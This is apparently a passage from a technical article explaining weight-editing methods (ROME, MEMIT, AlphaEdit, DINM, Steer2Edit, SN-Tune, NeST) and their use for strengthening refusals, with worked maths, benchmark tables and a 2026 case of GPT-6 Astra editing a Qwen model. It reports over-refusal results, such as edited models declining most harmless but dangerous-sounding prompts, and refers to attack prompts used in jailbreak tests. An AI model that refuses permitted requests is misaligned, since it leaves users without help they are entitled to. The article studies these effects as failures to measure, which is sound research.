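where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and therefore

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The formula for $\Lambda$ follows from requiring $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Its numerator is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. The vector $C^{-1}k_*$ determines how strongly the change affects every other key.

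The added matrix is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one. Like a LoRA update with $r = 1$, it can alter every weight in the matrix it is added to. In GPT-2 XL, that is about ten million weights, or just under 1% of the model.

Nobody can list the keys a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the activations produced by a sample of Wikipedia text. To find $k_*$, they place short random passages before the subject's name, record the activations at the name's last token, and average them.

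Gradient descent finds $v_*$ without changing any weights. It optimizes the vector so that the model answers "Paris" when $v_*$ replaces the layer's normal output at the last subject token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Imagine a layer with only two neurons and a two-number output. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that each key is its own value, and let the stored keys be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Then

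$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit should make the key $k_* = (1,0)$ produce $v_* = (0,1)$. Multiplying gives $C^{-1}k_* = (2/3, -1/3)$, whose product with $k_*$ is $2/3$. The desired change in output is $(0,1)-(1,0) = (-1,1)$, so $\Lambda = (-1.5, 1.5)$. The new matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&0.5\\1&-0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

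Any key $k$ has its output changed by $\Lambda$ times the overlap between $C^{-1}k_*$ and $k$:

| Key | Overlap with $C^{-1}k_*$ | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the edited key | 2/3 | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | −1/3 | $(0,1)$ | $(0.5,0.5)$ |
| $(1,1)$ | 1/3 | $(1,1)$ | $(0.5,1.5)$ |
| $(1,2)$ | 0 | $(1,2)$ | $(1,2)$ |

The key $(1,2)$ keeps its output because its overlap is zero. The output for $(0,1)$ changes, even though that key is at right angles to the edited key and is unrelated to the edit. Some of this collateral change is unavoidable when the stored keys already use every available direction.

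ROME uses the matrix $C$ to keep the total squared error on the two stored keys as small as possible, which it does by changing the outputs for both keys a little. A simpler edit that ignored $C$ would leave the output for $(0,1)$ unchanged but move the output for $(1,1)$ to $(0,2)$, giving a total squared error of 2, compared with 1 for ROME. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for keys that barely overlap, but facts about similar subjects can still have similar keys.

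### Results on facts

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE, a set of factual questions with paraphrases. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% after fine-tuning one layer. ROME also did well on paraphrases, although two methods trained on zsRE data did better.

Their harder benchmark with neighbouring subjects, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements that a model initially finds unlikely. An edit succeeds if the model now gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, while for neighbouring subjects the true answer should stay ahead. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

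| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a second network trained to predict weight changes | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well in all three columns. In 2022 this was strong evidence that a precise edit was possible, but the comparison included neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA. The scores also compare only the probabilities of two answers. When 15 volunteers read longer passages from edited models, they found ROME's passages more consistent with the new fact than those from the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. ROME edits also work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change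 what the model names as Seattle's landmark.

### The key identifies the subject, not the question

CounterFact's neighbour test covers the same question about other subjects, but not other questions about the edited subject. ROME's key makes errors on those questions likely. A transformer of this kind processes each token using only the text up to that point, so the activations at "Needle" are identical in "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by". The edited layer adds the same new vector in both cases, and the later layers have to use it only in the first.

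A ROME edit often also changes a model's answers to other questions about the same subject. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied ROME to recent versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with seven to nine billion weights. When they asked a different question about the edited subject, the models ranked the newly inserted answer above the correct one in 51% to 67% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. When they asked the edited question about other subjects, the rate was 15% to 20%, a few points higher than before editing.

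Some of this may come from how the software searches for the value vector. ROME and MEMIT use gradient descent with a large step size, then shrink the vector if it grows too long. Ye and colleagues found that the resulting vector still lies far outside the range of states the model normally produces. In a test with MEMIT on Llama, reducing the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 worked better than a more elaborate method designed to prevent this kind of error. The edit succeeded with either step size, so a high success rate does not rule out the problem.

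### MEMIT: many facts across several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its results get worse after a few dozen edits in a row. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands of facts together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, the main mathematical difference is that ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the error. It looks for a single change $\Delta$ that balances errors on the old pairs against errors on the new ones:

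$$\Delta = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the changes in output that the new facts require. $C_0$ is the estimate of $C$ multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old pairs count. In the two-dimensional example, if the new pair counts as much as each old one, MEMIT moves the output for $(1,0)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$ and the output for $(0,1)$ to $(0.2, 0.8)$. It makes 40% of the desired change and causes 40% of ROME's collateral change.

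MEMIT also spreads the edit over all the layers that causal tracing identifies, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8, to keep the change to each matrix small. It first computes what the hidden state should be after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the necessary change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The method recomputes the activations after changing each layer, because every change alters the keys in the layers above.

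After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's success rate was 98.9% on the edits themselves, 88.6% on paraphrases, and 73.7% on neighbouring subjects, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in sequence, scored about 50% on all three, which is no better than guessing because each test compares two answers.

The fine-tuning baseline in this comparison succeeded on 99.4% of the edits, but its score for neighbours fell to 46.9% and its text became highly repetitive. MEMIT's formula-based editing was more precise here, but it took over seven hours because the software calculated the value vectors one by one. Fine-tuning took about 29 minutes.

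### AlphaEdit: protecting stored keys

MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the trade by allowing changes only in directions that the stored keys don't use. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and construct a projection $P$ that removes every direction in which those keys lie, so that $PK_0 = 0$. Multiplying any proposed change by $P$ then leaves the stored outputs as they were:

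$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta PK_0 = WK_0$$

The editor can now fit $\Delta$ to the new facts without including the old ones in the calculation. Separate penalties discourage large changes and interference with earlier edits.

This works only if some directions are unused. In the two-dimensional example, the three stored keys span the whole plane, so $P$ would be zero and AlphaEdit could not change anything. If only the key $(1,2)$ needed protection, the direction $(2,-1)$ would be free. Without the penalty on large changes, the projected edit would then produce exactly the matrix that ROME produced above. The output for $(1,2)$ would stay the same, but the output for $(0,1)$ would still change because that key was not protected.

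In real models, the stored keys use nearly every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^T$, which measures how much the keys use it, is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate and covers only keys similar to those in the sample.

In a test of 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, made in batches of 100, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. For neighbouring subjects, AlphaEdit scored 67.9%, ahead of MEMIT (51.6%) and ROME (49.4%) but well below the unedited model's 89.5%. This score would not have dropped if AlphaEdit's protection had covered the neighbours' keys.

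Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores on the original three models. AlphaEdit did even better on Qwen2.5-3B, with a success rate of 99.8% and only a four-point drop for neighbours, but its success rate on Gemma-2-2B was 45.3%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because Gemma-2 rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the state, whereas AlphaEdit's calculation assumes the output is added unchanged. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to chance on the test, so that result is hard to interpret.

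In four models that they edited further, the success rate was only about 50% after 5,000 edits. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) attribute this kind of decline to AlphaEdit's use of one fixed projection. AlphaEdit also penalizes changes that disturb facts it has already edited, and as these facts accumulate, the penalty makes further edits harder. EvoEdit updates the projection after each batch by removing the directions that the new keys use. In *MEMOIR*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) instead leave the original matrix unchanged and store edits in an added matrix, which the model uses only for prompts that resemble an edited prompt. This requires extra computation at run time.

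### Why a refusal is harder to edit than a fact

All of these methods need a key and a value, and a fact supplies both. The key comes from the last token of the subject's name, and the new object, often a single word, provides a definite target for optimizing the value. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues note that MEMIT handles only facts of this form and doesn't cover, for example, procedural knowledge or mathematical or spatial reasoning.

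A refusal has no subject token. Suppose the company with the cleaning-products assistant used "bleach" as the subject and chose a value that made the model refuse. "Bleach: what can I mix with it to make a poisonous gas?" and "Bleach: what should I do if I have breathed in the fumes?" have identical activations at "bleach", so the edit would push the model towards refusing both. Ye and colleagues found the same error with facts, and here it would block first-aid advice. The edit could also miss a request that described the chemical without naming it. MEMIT could accept thousands of such subjects, but a longer list would not help, because the danger in a request usually comes from the combination of words.

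A refusal has no single target word either. The model might begin with "I'm sorry", "I can't help with that" or a warning, and could still go on to give the instructions, so making "sorry" more likely at the start doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is safe. The optimization would need to cover whole answers, and so would the test of whether the edit worked, whereas CounterFact only compares the probabilities of two answers.

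The formula can work with any key and value. To use it for refusals, an editor would need an activation pattern that dangerous requests share and harmless questions about the same chemicals lack, and an output that reliably leads the model to decline.

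## Editing refusals and toxic output by direct weight changes

Researchers have adapted weight editing from facts to refusals by using whole prompts in place of the subject's name and whole answers in place of the target word. One method briefly trains a single weight matrix on one example. Others calculate the weight change from the difference between the model's activations on two kinds of text.

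### DINM: one example and one matrix

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, introduced a method called DINM, short for Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring. It starts from a harmful request combined with an attack prompt, which is text designed to get around refusals. It also needs one safe answer and one unsafe answer. The method runs the model on both answers and picks the layer after which the two states are furthest apart:

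$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \right\rVert_2$$

Every layer adds to the state, so the distance between two states tends to grow with depth. The rule may therefore be biased towards late layers, whether or not they cause the unsafe answer.

DINM then trains the down-projection of that layer for a few steps and freezes everything else. In Llama-2-7B this matrix has about 45 million weights, or 0.7% of the model. Training minimizes

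$$-c\,\log P_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid q)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid q)\right)$$

The first term makes the whole safe answer $y_{\text{safe}}$ more likely after the harmful request $x$. The second term penalizes any change in the model's predictions for an ordinary question $q$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

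The method also appends a sentence to every user request, asking for a correct answer if the request is reasonable. Wang and colleagues note that this sentence helps the model reject unsafe requests, so the weight change may not account for all of the improvement.

To test the method, they built a benchmark called SafeEdit. It combines 540 harmful questions from nine categories with 48 attack prompts, and a classifier judges whether each answer is safe. The benchmark varies the question and the attack prompt separately to measure how far an edit generalizes. These are the percentages of safe answers:

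| Test request | Llama-2-7B-Chat before | After | Mistral-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one used for the edit | 44.4 | 96.0 | 41.3 | 95.4 |
| Same question, no attack prompt | 84.3 | 95.6 | 50.0 | 99.2 |
| Same question, different attack prompt | 22.0 | 77.3 | 47.2 | 95.0 |
| Different question, same attack prompt | 46.6 | 96.6 | 43.3 | 99.6 |
| Different question and attack prompt | 21.2 | 77.5 | 48.7 | 93.6 |

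Averaged over the last four rows, Llama-2 gave safe answers 86.7% of the time after a DINM edit and 74.0% after an edit with FT-L, an existing method that fine-tunes one layer. The gap was much larger for Mistral, at 96.8% with DINM and 57.4% with FT-L.

An edit made from one request thus changed the answers to many others, which suggests that it strengthened a general tendency to refuse. Such a tendency could also affect harmless requests, but SafeEdit has no harmless questions on dangerous topics. Its tests of general ability cover trivia and summarization. Mistral's score fell from 51.2% to 47.5% on trivia and from 16.4 to 13.0 on summarization, while Llama-2's losses were smaller.

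The edited models also wrote more repetitive text. SafeEdit measures the fluency of answers to harmful requests by the variety of their word sequences, so repetition lowers the score. The score fell from 6.66 to 5.28 for Llama-2 and from 5.34 to 4.58 for Mistral. A classifier can count a repetitive answer as safe even when it would be useless to the reader.

Lee and colleagues found that DPO leaves toxic neurons almost unchanged. Partly in response, Wang and colleagues designed DINM, and they conclude that it makes the edited weights themselves somewhat less toxic.

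### How a rank-one edit works like steering

The other methods calculate a weight change without training the model, and most of them build on steering vectors. The link between the two takes one line of algebra. If a matrix $W$ receives an input $x$, adding the outer product of two vectors $d$ and $u$ gives

$$(W + d\,u^T)\,x = Wx + d\,(u^T x)$$

Since $u^T x$ is a single number, the edit moves the output along the direction $d$ by an amount that depends on the input. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount of $d$ for every input. ROME's formula also has this input-dependent form, with a $u$ that makes $u^T x$ largest for the edited subject.

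Suppose that $d$ leads the cleaning-products assistant to refuse, and that $u^T x$ is 3 for a request for a gas recipe and 0.1 for a question about first aid. The edit pushes the assistant towards refusal 30 times as hard for the first request as for the second, whereas a fixed steering vector would push equally hard for both. The edit's effect differs between requests only through $u^T x$, so if $u$ picks out a feature that is nearly constant across prompts, the edit behaves like a fixed steering vector.

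Steering a model more strongly along one direction can produce a different behaviour instead of more of the same one. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), a single steering vector makes a model perform a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each work alone but produce an unrelated behaviour when added together. These vectors were trained to have these effects, so a typical refusal direction may be more predictable. But the strength of a weight edit varies from token to token, so testing at one typical strength is not enough.

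### From a steering signal to many small edits

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, start with a probe, a toxicity classifier like the one Lee and colleagues trained on the model's states. They use the probe to choose a small set of weights and the direction in which to shift them. If the chosen weights are a neuron's reading vector $k$, the shift changes it to $k + \alpha p$, where $p$ is the probe's direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. For a model state $x$, the neuron's input changes from $x \cdot k$ to $x \cdot k + \alpha\,(x \cdot p)$, so the neuron responds differently to states that the probe classifies as toxic. The method requires training only the probe, and it reduced toxicity by up to 90% on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations.

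Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, spread a steering signal over attention heads and MLP neurons. For refusals, the method works as follows:

1. Collect the model's refusals of harmful requests and its helpful answers to ordinary ones. In each layer, average the attention output over each group and subtract one average from the other. Do the same for the MLP output. The results are the steering vectors $v$.
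2. For each head or neuron $i$, take the matrix $W_i$ with which it writes to the state and its average input $\mu_i$. Calculate $g_i = \cos(v_i, W_i\mu_i)$, which measures how closely its average output points along the steering vector.
3. Add the rank-one change $\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\, d_i u_i^T$, where $d_i$ is $v_i$ scaled to length 1 and $u_i$ is $W_i^T v_i$ scaled to length 1.

This choice of $u_i$ makes the edit strongest on inputs for which the head or neuron already writes most along $v_i$, in either direction. The size of the edit depends on a threshold $t = \alpha\rho$, where $\rho$ limits the total amount of editing and $\alpha$ controls how many parts the method leaves alone. A head or neuron gets no edit if $|g_i|$ is at or below $t$. Otherwise $\lambda_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$, and its size is

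$$|\lambda_i| = \frac{|g_i| - t}{\rho - t}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.16. A head with $g = 0.20$ gets $\lambda = 1$, one with $g = 0.10$ gets no edit, and one with $g = -0.18$ gets $\lambda = -0.5$. On an average input, both edits push towards refusal, because $\lambda_i$ and $u_i^T\mu_i$ always have the same sign. On a particular prompt, the push can be weaker or point away from refusal.

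Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using harmful requests with two kinds of automatically generated attack text. The edit raised the share of requests refused from 49.9% to 88.2%, but the model's average score on school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions fell by about a fifth, from 35.5% to 28.0%. Ordinary steering did worse at the same level of general ability, with Steer2Edit outperforming the best steering method by an average of 17.2% across Llama-2 and a Mistral model.

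They also measured over-refusal, using about 1,000 harmless requests that cautious models often decline. The original Llama-2 refused 60.1% of them, and the edited model refused about 66%. A steering vector led to roughly the same rate of over-refusal but had raised refusals of harmful requests to only 60.5%. The edit was therefore much better targeted than steering, although the original model already refused most of these harmless requests.

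The choice of $u$ matters a lot. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with the average input, which makes the push nearly uniform, Llama-2 refused almost as many harmful requests (87.9%), but its general score fell to 21.8%. When they spread the edit over every head and neuron, the model refused almost nothing and answered few questions correctly. The best edits changed a few attention heads, mostly in later layers. Zhao and colleagues' search of Llama-2 also pointed to attention, but in the early layers.

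AlphaEdit, a fact-editing method that protects stored keys, raised Llama-2's refusal rate only from 49.9% to 50.3% when Sun and colleagues applied it to refusals. They used activations from harmful prompts as keys and outputs from refusals as values, and protected ordinary prompts. They attribute the small effect to the protection being too restrictive, but they also edited only one MLP layer, a third of the way through the network. DINM produced a large change in the same model by editing one MLP matrix, so editing a single layer can work, at least with some training and a different choice of layer.

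Full fine-tuning also raised refusals in this comparison, but it often sharply reduced general ability, while LoRA with $r = 1$ changed little. This is weak evidence against training, because both baselines were trained only on refusals of harmful requests. Adding harmless requests with helpful answers, as Behrouzi and colleagues did, lets the model learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

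### Copying refusals from English to other languages

Models often refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, try to close this gap with one calculation. They first find "safety neurons", which are MLP neurons whose activations differ clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but by very different amounts. It helped less in languages with little training data because they shared fewer safety neurons with English.

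The method therefore changes the weights that read into a language's safety neurons, so that harmful requests in that language produce activations closer to the English ones. Its main inputs are translated harmful prompts, translated harmless prompts and the English activations to be copied. The change $\Delta W$ minimizes

$$\lVert X_h\,\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_s\,\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

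Each row of $X_h$ is the layer's input for a harmful request in the other language, and each row of $X_s$ is its input for a harmless one. $D$ is the gap between the English activations and those the current weights produce. The first term closes the gap, the second discourages changes on harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. Liang and colleagues ignore the neurons' nonlinearity to get a formula, so the match to English is approximate.

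Without a limit on rank, the solution is

$$\Delta W = \left(X_h^T X_h + \gamma X_s^T X_s + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X_h^T D$$

The method then reduces this to a chosen rank $r$, so that a few examples can't determine too detailed a change. The formula is the transposed form of MEMIT's, apart from the $\lambda I$ term, with harmless prompts in place of the stored facts.

Like MEMIT, the formula balances changing some outputs against preserving others. If a harmful and a harmless request produced identical inputs to the layer, no choice of its weights could separate them. With $\gamma = 1$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the edit would close half the gap for the harmful request and shift the output for the harmless one by the same amount.

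Liang and colleagues tested models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families in eight languages. They report that attack success rates dropped substantially for languages with little training data, with a negligible effect on general reasoning. The reasoning result does not rule out over-refusal, because a model could keep its reasoning scores and still refuse more harmless questions in those languages.

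### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

A dispute in November 2026 centred on the link between weight edits and steering. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient training. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra edited about 0.016% of the weights and raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

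Most of the gain came from reducing how often Qwen repeated the same lines of reasoning until it ran out of space. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the share of answers reaching the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. Qwen's score on an instruction-following test rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, because it had been getting stuck there too.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a repetitive version of the same reasoning. The difference between the model's average states on the two kinds of text gave a direction $d$ for looping. In two MLP layers, Astra then changed the writing vectors of the 64 neurons that contributed most to this direction:

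$$w_j \to w_j - 6\,(d^T w_j)\,d$$

Subtracting the component along $d$ once would remove it, but subtracting it six times reverses it, so a neuron that used to add 1 unit of $d$ now adds −5. In each layer, the edit equals $d\,u^T$, where $u_j = -6\,(d^T w_j)$ for the edited neurons and zero for the rest.

Takehi and colleagues presented the result as a sign that language models will soon optimize weights directly by reasoning about them. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, disagreed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026). They showed that the edit is a special case of context-dependent steering, because it pushes activations along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They also improved the edit by training $u$ while keeping $d$ the same. Astra's short invented texts did give a much better direction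 than Qwen's real answers.

The edit can correctly be described as either a weight change or steering, since Astra changed stored weights and the change has the effect of steering. The disagreement is over how new the method is. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra wrote Python programs and ran the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, much as a human engineer might, rather than working out the repair just by reading the weights.

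Simpler methods came close or did as well. Barry kept Astra's layers and direction but chose $u$ by linear programming, a standard optimization method. That edit changed an eighth as many weights and scored 51.7%, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. With a direction calculated from Qwen's own answers, without a language model's help, the score was 47.8%.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, tried sparse gradient training, which took two to nine minutes on one processor. The trained edits scored about 46% under the original token limit, against 52.1% for Astra's edit, but they did better than Astra's at every limit up to 16,000 tokens. A combination of the two reached 62.2%. The training had concentrated on inputs that barely vary, so $u^T x$ was almost constant. As expected from the algebra, adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined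 to those inputs.

The edit seems to have removed an obstacle without adding mathematical skill. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model already scored 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode off. Astra's attempts on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

This case concerns mathematics, not values. The MIT researchers also ran a sycophancy test, but Astra only had to identify which version of Gemma 3 was sycophantic, not change it. According to Honnibal's summary, Astra failed when it could only analyse the weights and succeeded in all three trials when it could also see the model's attention patterns.

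Looping is also an easier target than refusal. Endless repetition is never the right response, so an edit can suppress it strongly on every prompt. An edit that increased refusal just as indiscriminately would stop the cleaning-products assistant from giving first-aid advice.

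## Fine-tuning only the neurons tied to refusal

Sparse fine-tuning trains a model in the ordinary way but changes only a small, chosen set of weights. Gradient descent works out the change from example prompts and answers, so nobody has to specify an activation pattern and a target output in advance, as they would when editing by formula.

### Training inside a mask

The procedure has four steps:

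1. Use a localization method to choose the neurons or weights that matter for refusal.
2. Build a mask $M$, which has a 1 for every weight that may change and a 0 for every other weight.
3. Run the whole model on training examples, then compute the usual loss and its gradient.
4. Multiply the gradient by the mask, update the weights, and return to step 3.

Each update is therefore

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\left(M \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)\right)$$

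where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size (the learning rate), $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. Suppose three weights have gradients of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, the mask is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the step size is 0.1. The first weight falls by 0.04 and the other two stay the same.

The loss still depends on the whole network. If the mask covers only the apology neuron in the cleaning-products assistant, training adjusts that neuron according to what all the later layers do with its output. Those layers keep their weights, but their input changes, so their activations can change too. The training examples matter as much as the mask. If every example is a refusal, the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to activate the apology neuron on every prompt.

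### SN-Tune: fifty refusals and a few minutes

Zhao and colleagues applied this procedure to the safety neurons they had found in attention and MLP layers. Their method, SN-Tune, used 50 documents in which a model refuses a harmful question. It went through them once, with a learning rate of one millionth, which took two to four minutes. They then tried direct harmful requests and three kinds of automated attack on each model, and averaged the four attack success rates into a "harmful score", in percent:

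| Model | Before | SN-Tune | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 98.8 | 5.3 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 100.0 | 13.5 | 92.5 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 100.0 | 13.8 | 87.5 |

The base models had no instruction or safety training. Circuit breakers, an existing defence that uses LoRA to divert the model's internal states when they start to lead to harmful text, took 21 to 43 minutes to train. After SN-Tune, scores on three general tests stayed about the same or rose.

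These results depend on stopping training early. When Zhao and colleagues trained the base Llama-2 for one pass at the usual learning rate, its average general score was 31.6. After three passes, it was only 6.8, even at a tenth of that rate. Ten passes brought both the harmful score and the general score to zero.

Zhao and colleagues showed that disabling random neurons barely affects refusals, but they did not try training random neurons. They also didn't compare SN-Tune with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Their results show that training these neurons can work, but not that it works because of the choice of neurons.

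Two later teams reran SN-Tune and found opposite problems. Behrouzi and colleagues found that it raised the average attack success rate across ten models from 44.5% to 50.4%. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied it to the base Llama-3-8B and got an attack success rate of zero, but the model refused 86.4% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest, and its score on school mathematics fell from 50.3% to 31.5%.

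The second failure resembles the damage Zhao and colleagues saw from training too long. Yu, Huang and colleagues trained LoRA matrices for 16 passes with a much higher learning rate. The first failure is harder to explain because Behrouzi and colleagues don't list their training settings for SN-Tune. Neither rerun closely replicates the original, but together they suggest that the method needs careful tuning for each model and dataset.

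### NeST: one update for each group of neurons

Behrouzi and colleagues' own method, NeST, which nearly matched full fine-tuning, selects MLP neurons whose activations best separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. It then groups the neurons in each layer that respond to similar prompts, and every neuron in a group receives the same update:

$$k_i' = k_i + u_{c(i)}$$

Here $k_i$ is the reading vector of neuron $i$, $c(i)$ is its group, and $u_{c(i)}$ is the vector learned for that group. In a gated MLP, NeST does this separately for each of the two sets of reading vectors.

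Suppose a layer has a state of 4,096 numbers and 50 selected neurons in two groups. Learning a separate update for each neuron would mean training 204,800 numbers, while sharing one update within each group reduces this to 8,192. All 204,800 weights still change, so NeST edits many more weights than the 0.4 million parameters it trains on average. When Behrouzi and colleagues gave every selected neuron its own update, they trained 5.3 million numbers on average, which is roughly how many weights the standard version changes.

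Grouping the updates saves parameters but makes the model slightly less safe. The attack success rate was 0.3% with separate updates, 1.1% with grouped updates, and 1.5% with a single group per layer. Selecting more neurons also improved safety. A looser threshold reduced the rate to 0.5%, and a stricter one raised it to 3.7%.

Some of the baselines that Behrouzi and colleagues compared with NeST look weak. LoRA used only $r = 1$, and its attack success rate ranged from 1.4% on the smallest Llama to 19.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. Circuit breakers had an attack success rate of 27.1% with their original training data. Adding Behrouzi and colleagues' own harmful prompts raised the rate to 61.9%, higher than with no training at all, which may be due more to the set-up than to the defence.

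NeST also didn't compare its results with training an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the same way. Its success could therefore come from training the right neurons, or from training any small set of neurons on 20,000 well-chosen examples.

### Safety Circuit Alignment and its random control

Yu, Huang and colleagues ran this control. Their method, Safety Circuit Alignment, first searches for a "refusal circuit" in a model before its safety training. As in *SafeSeek*, the search learns on-off switches, here one for each row of the MLP matrices. It looks for a set of rows such that the model refuses when all the other rows are off and complies when the selected rows are off. The search selected fewer than 1% of the rows.

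Pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, and disabling the circuit removed nearly all of these refusals. With only the selected MLP rows on, the models refused every harmful request in a separate dataset. But the search used no harmless prompts, so a circuit that made the model refuse everything would also have passed. Repeated searches of the same model found circuits with an average overlap of only 0.26, which is further evidence that refusal has no single location.

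The method then trains the model with LoRA, but only the circuit's rows can change:

$$W' = W + M B A$$

Here $M$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each row in the circuit and a 0 elsewhere. The attention layers stay frozen. For the control, Yu, Huang and colleagues used the same number of random rows. They trained each version four times and tested it on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. These are the average attack success rates in percent, with standard deviations:

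| Model | Before | Refusal circuit | Random rows | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.31 | 5.48 ± 3.27 | 20.28 ± 6.00 | 14.80 (11.48 to 18.55) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.96 | 11.32 ± 5.51 | 19.81 ± 3.43 | 8.49 (4.72 to 12.42) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.62 | 5.35 ± 2.44 | 12.58 ± 7.00 | 7.23 (3.77 to 10.85) |

The choice of rows made a difference in all three models, but training random rows still produced 67% of the circuit's improvement in Llama, 63% in Qwen and 79% in Mistral. Most of the benefit came from safety training on a small part of the MLP layers, regardless of which part.

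The intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The evidence is stronger for Llama, which has a larger set of 18 random-row runs. The lowest attack success rate among these was 11.3%, higher than the highest rate among the circuit runs, 8.8%.

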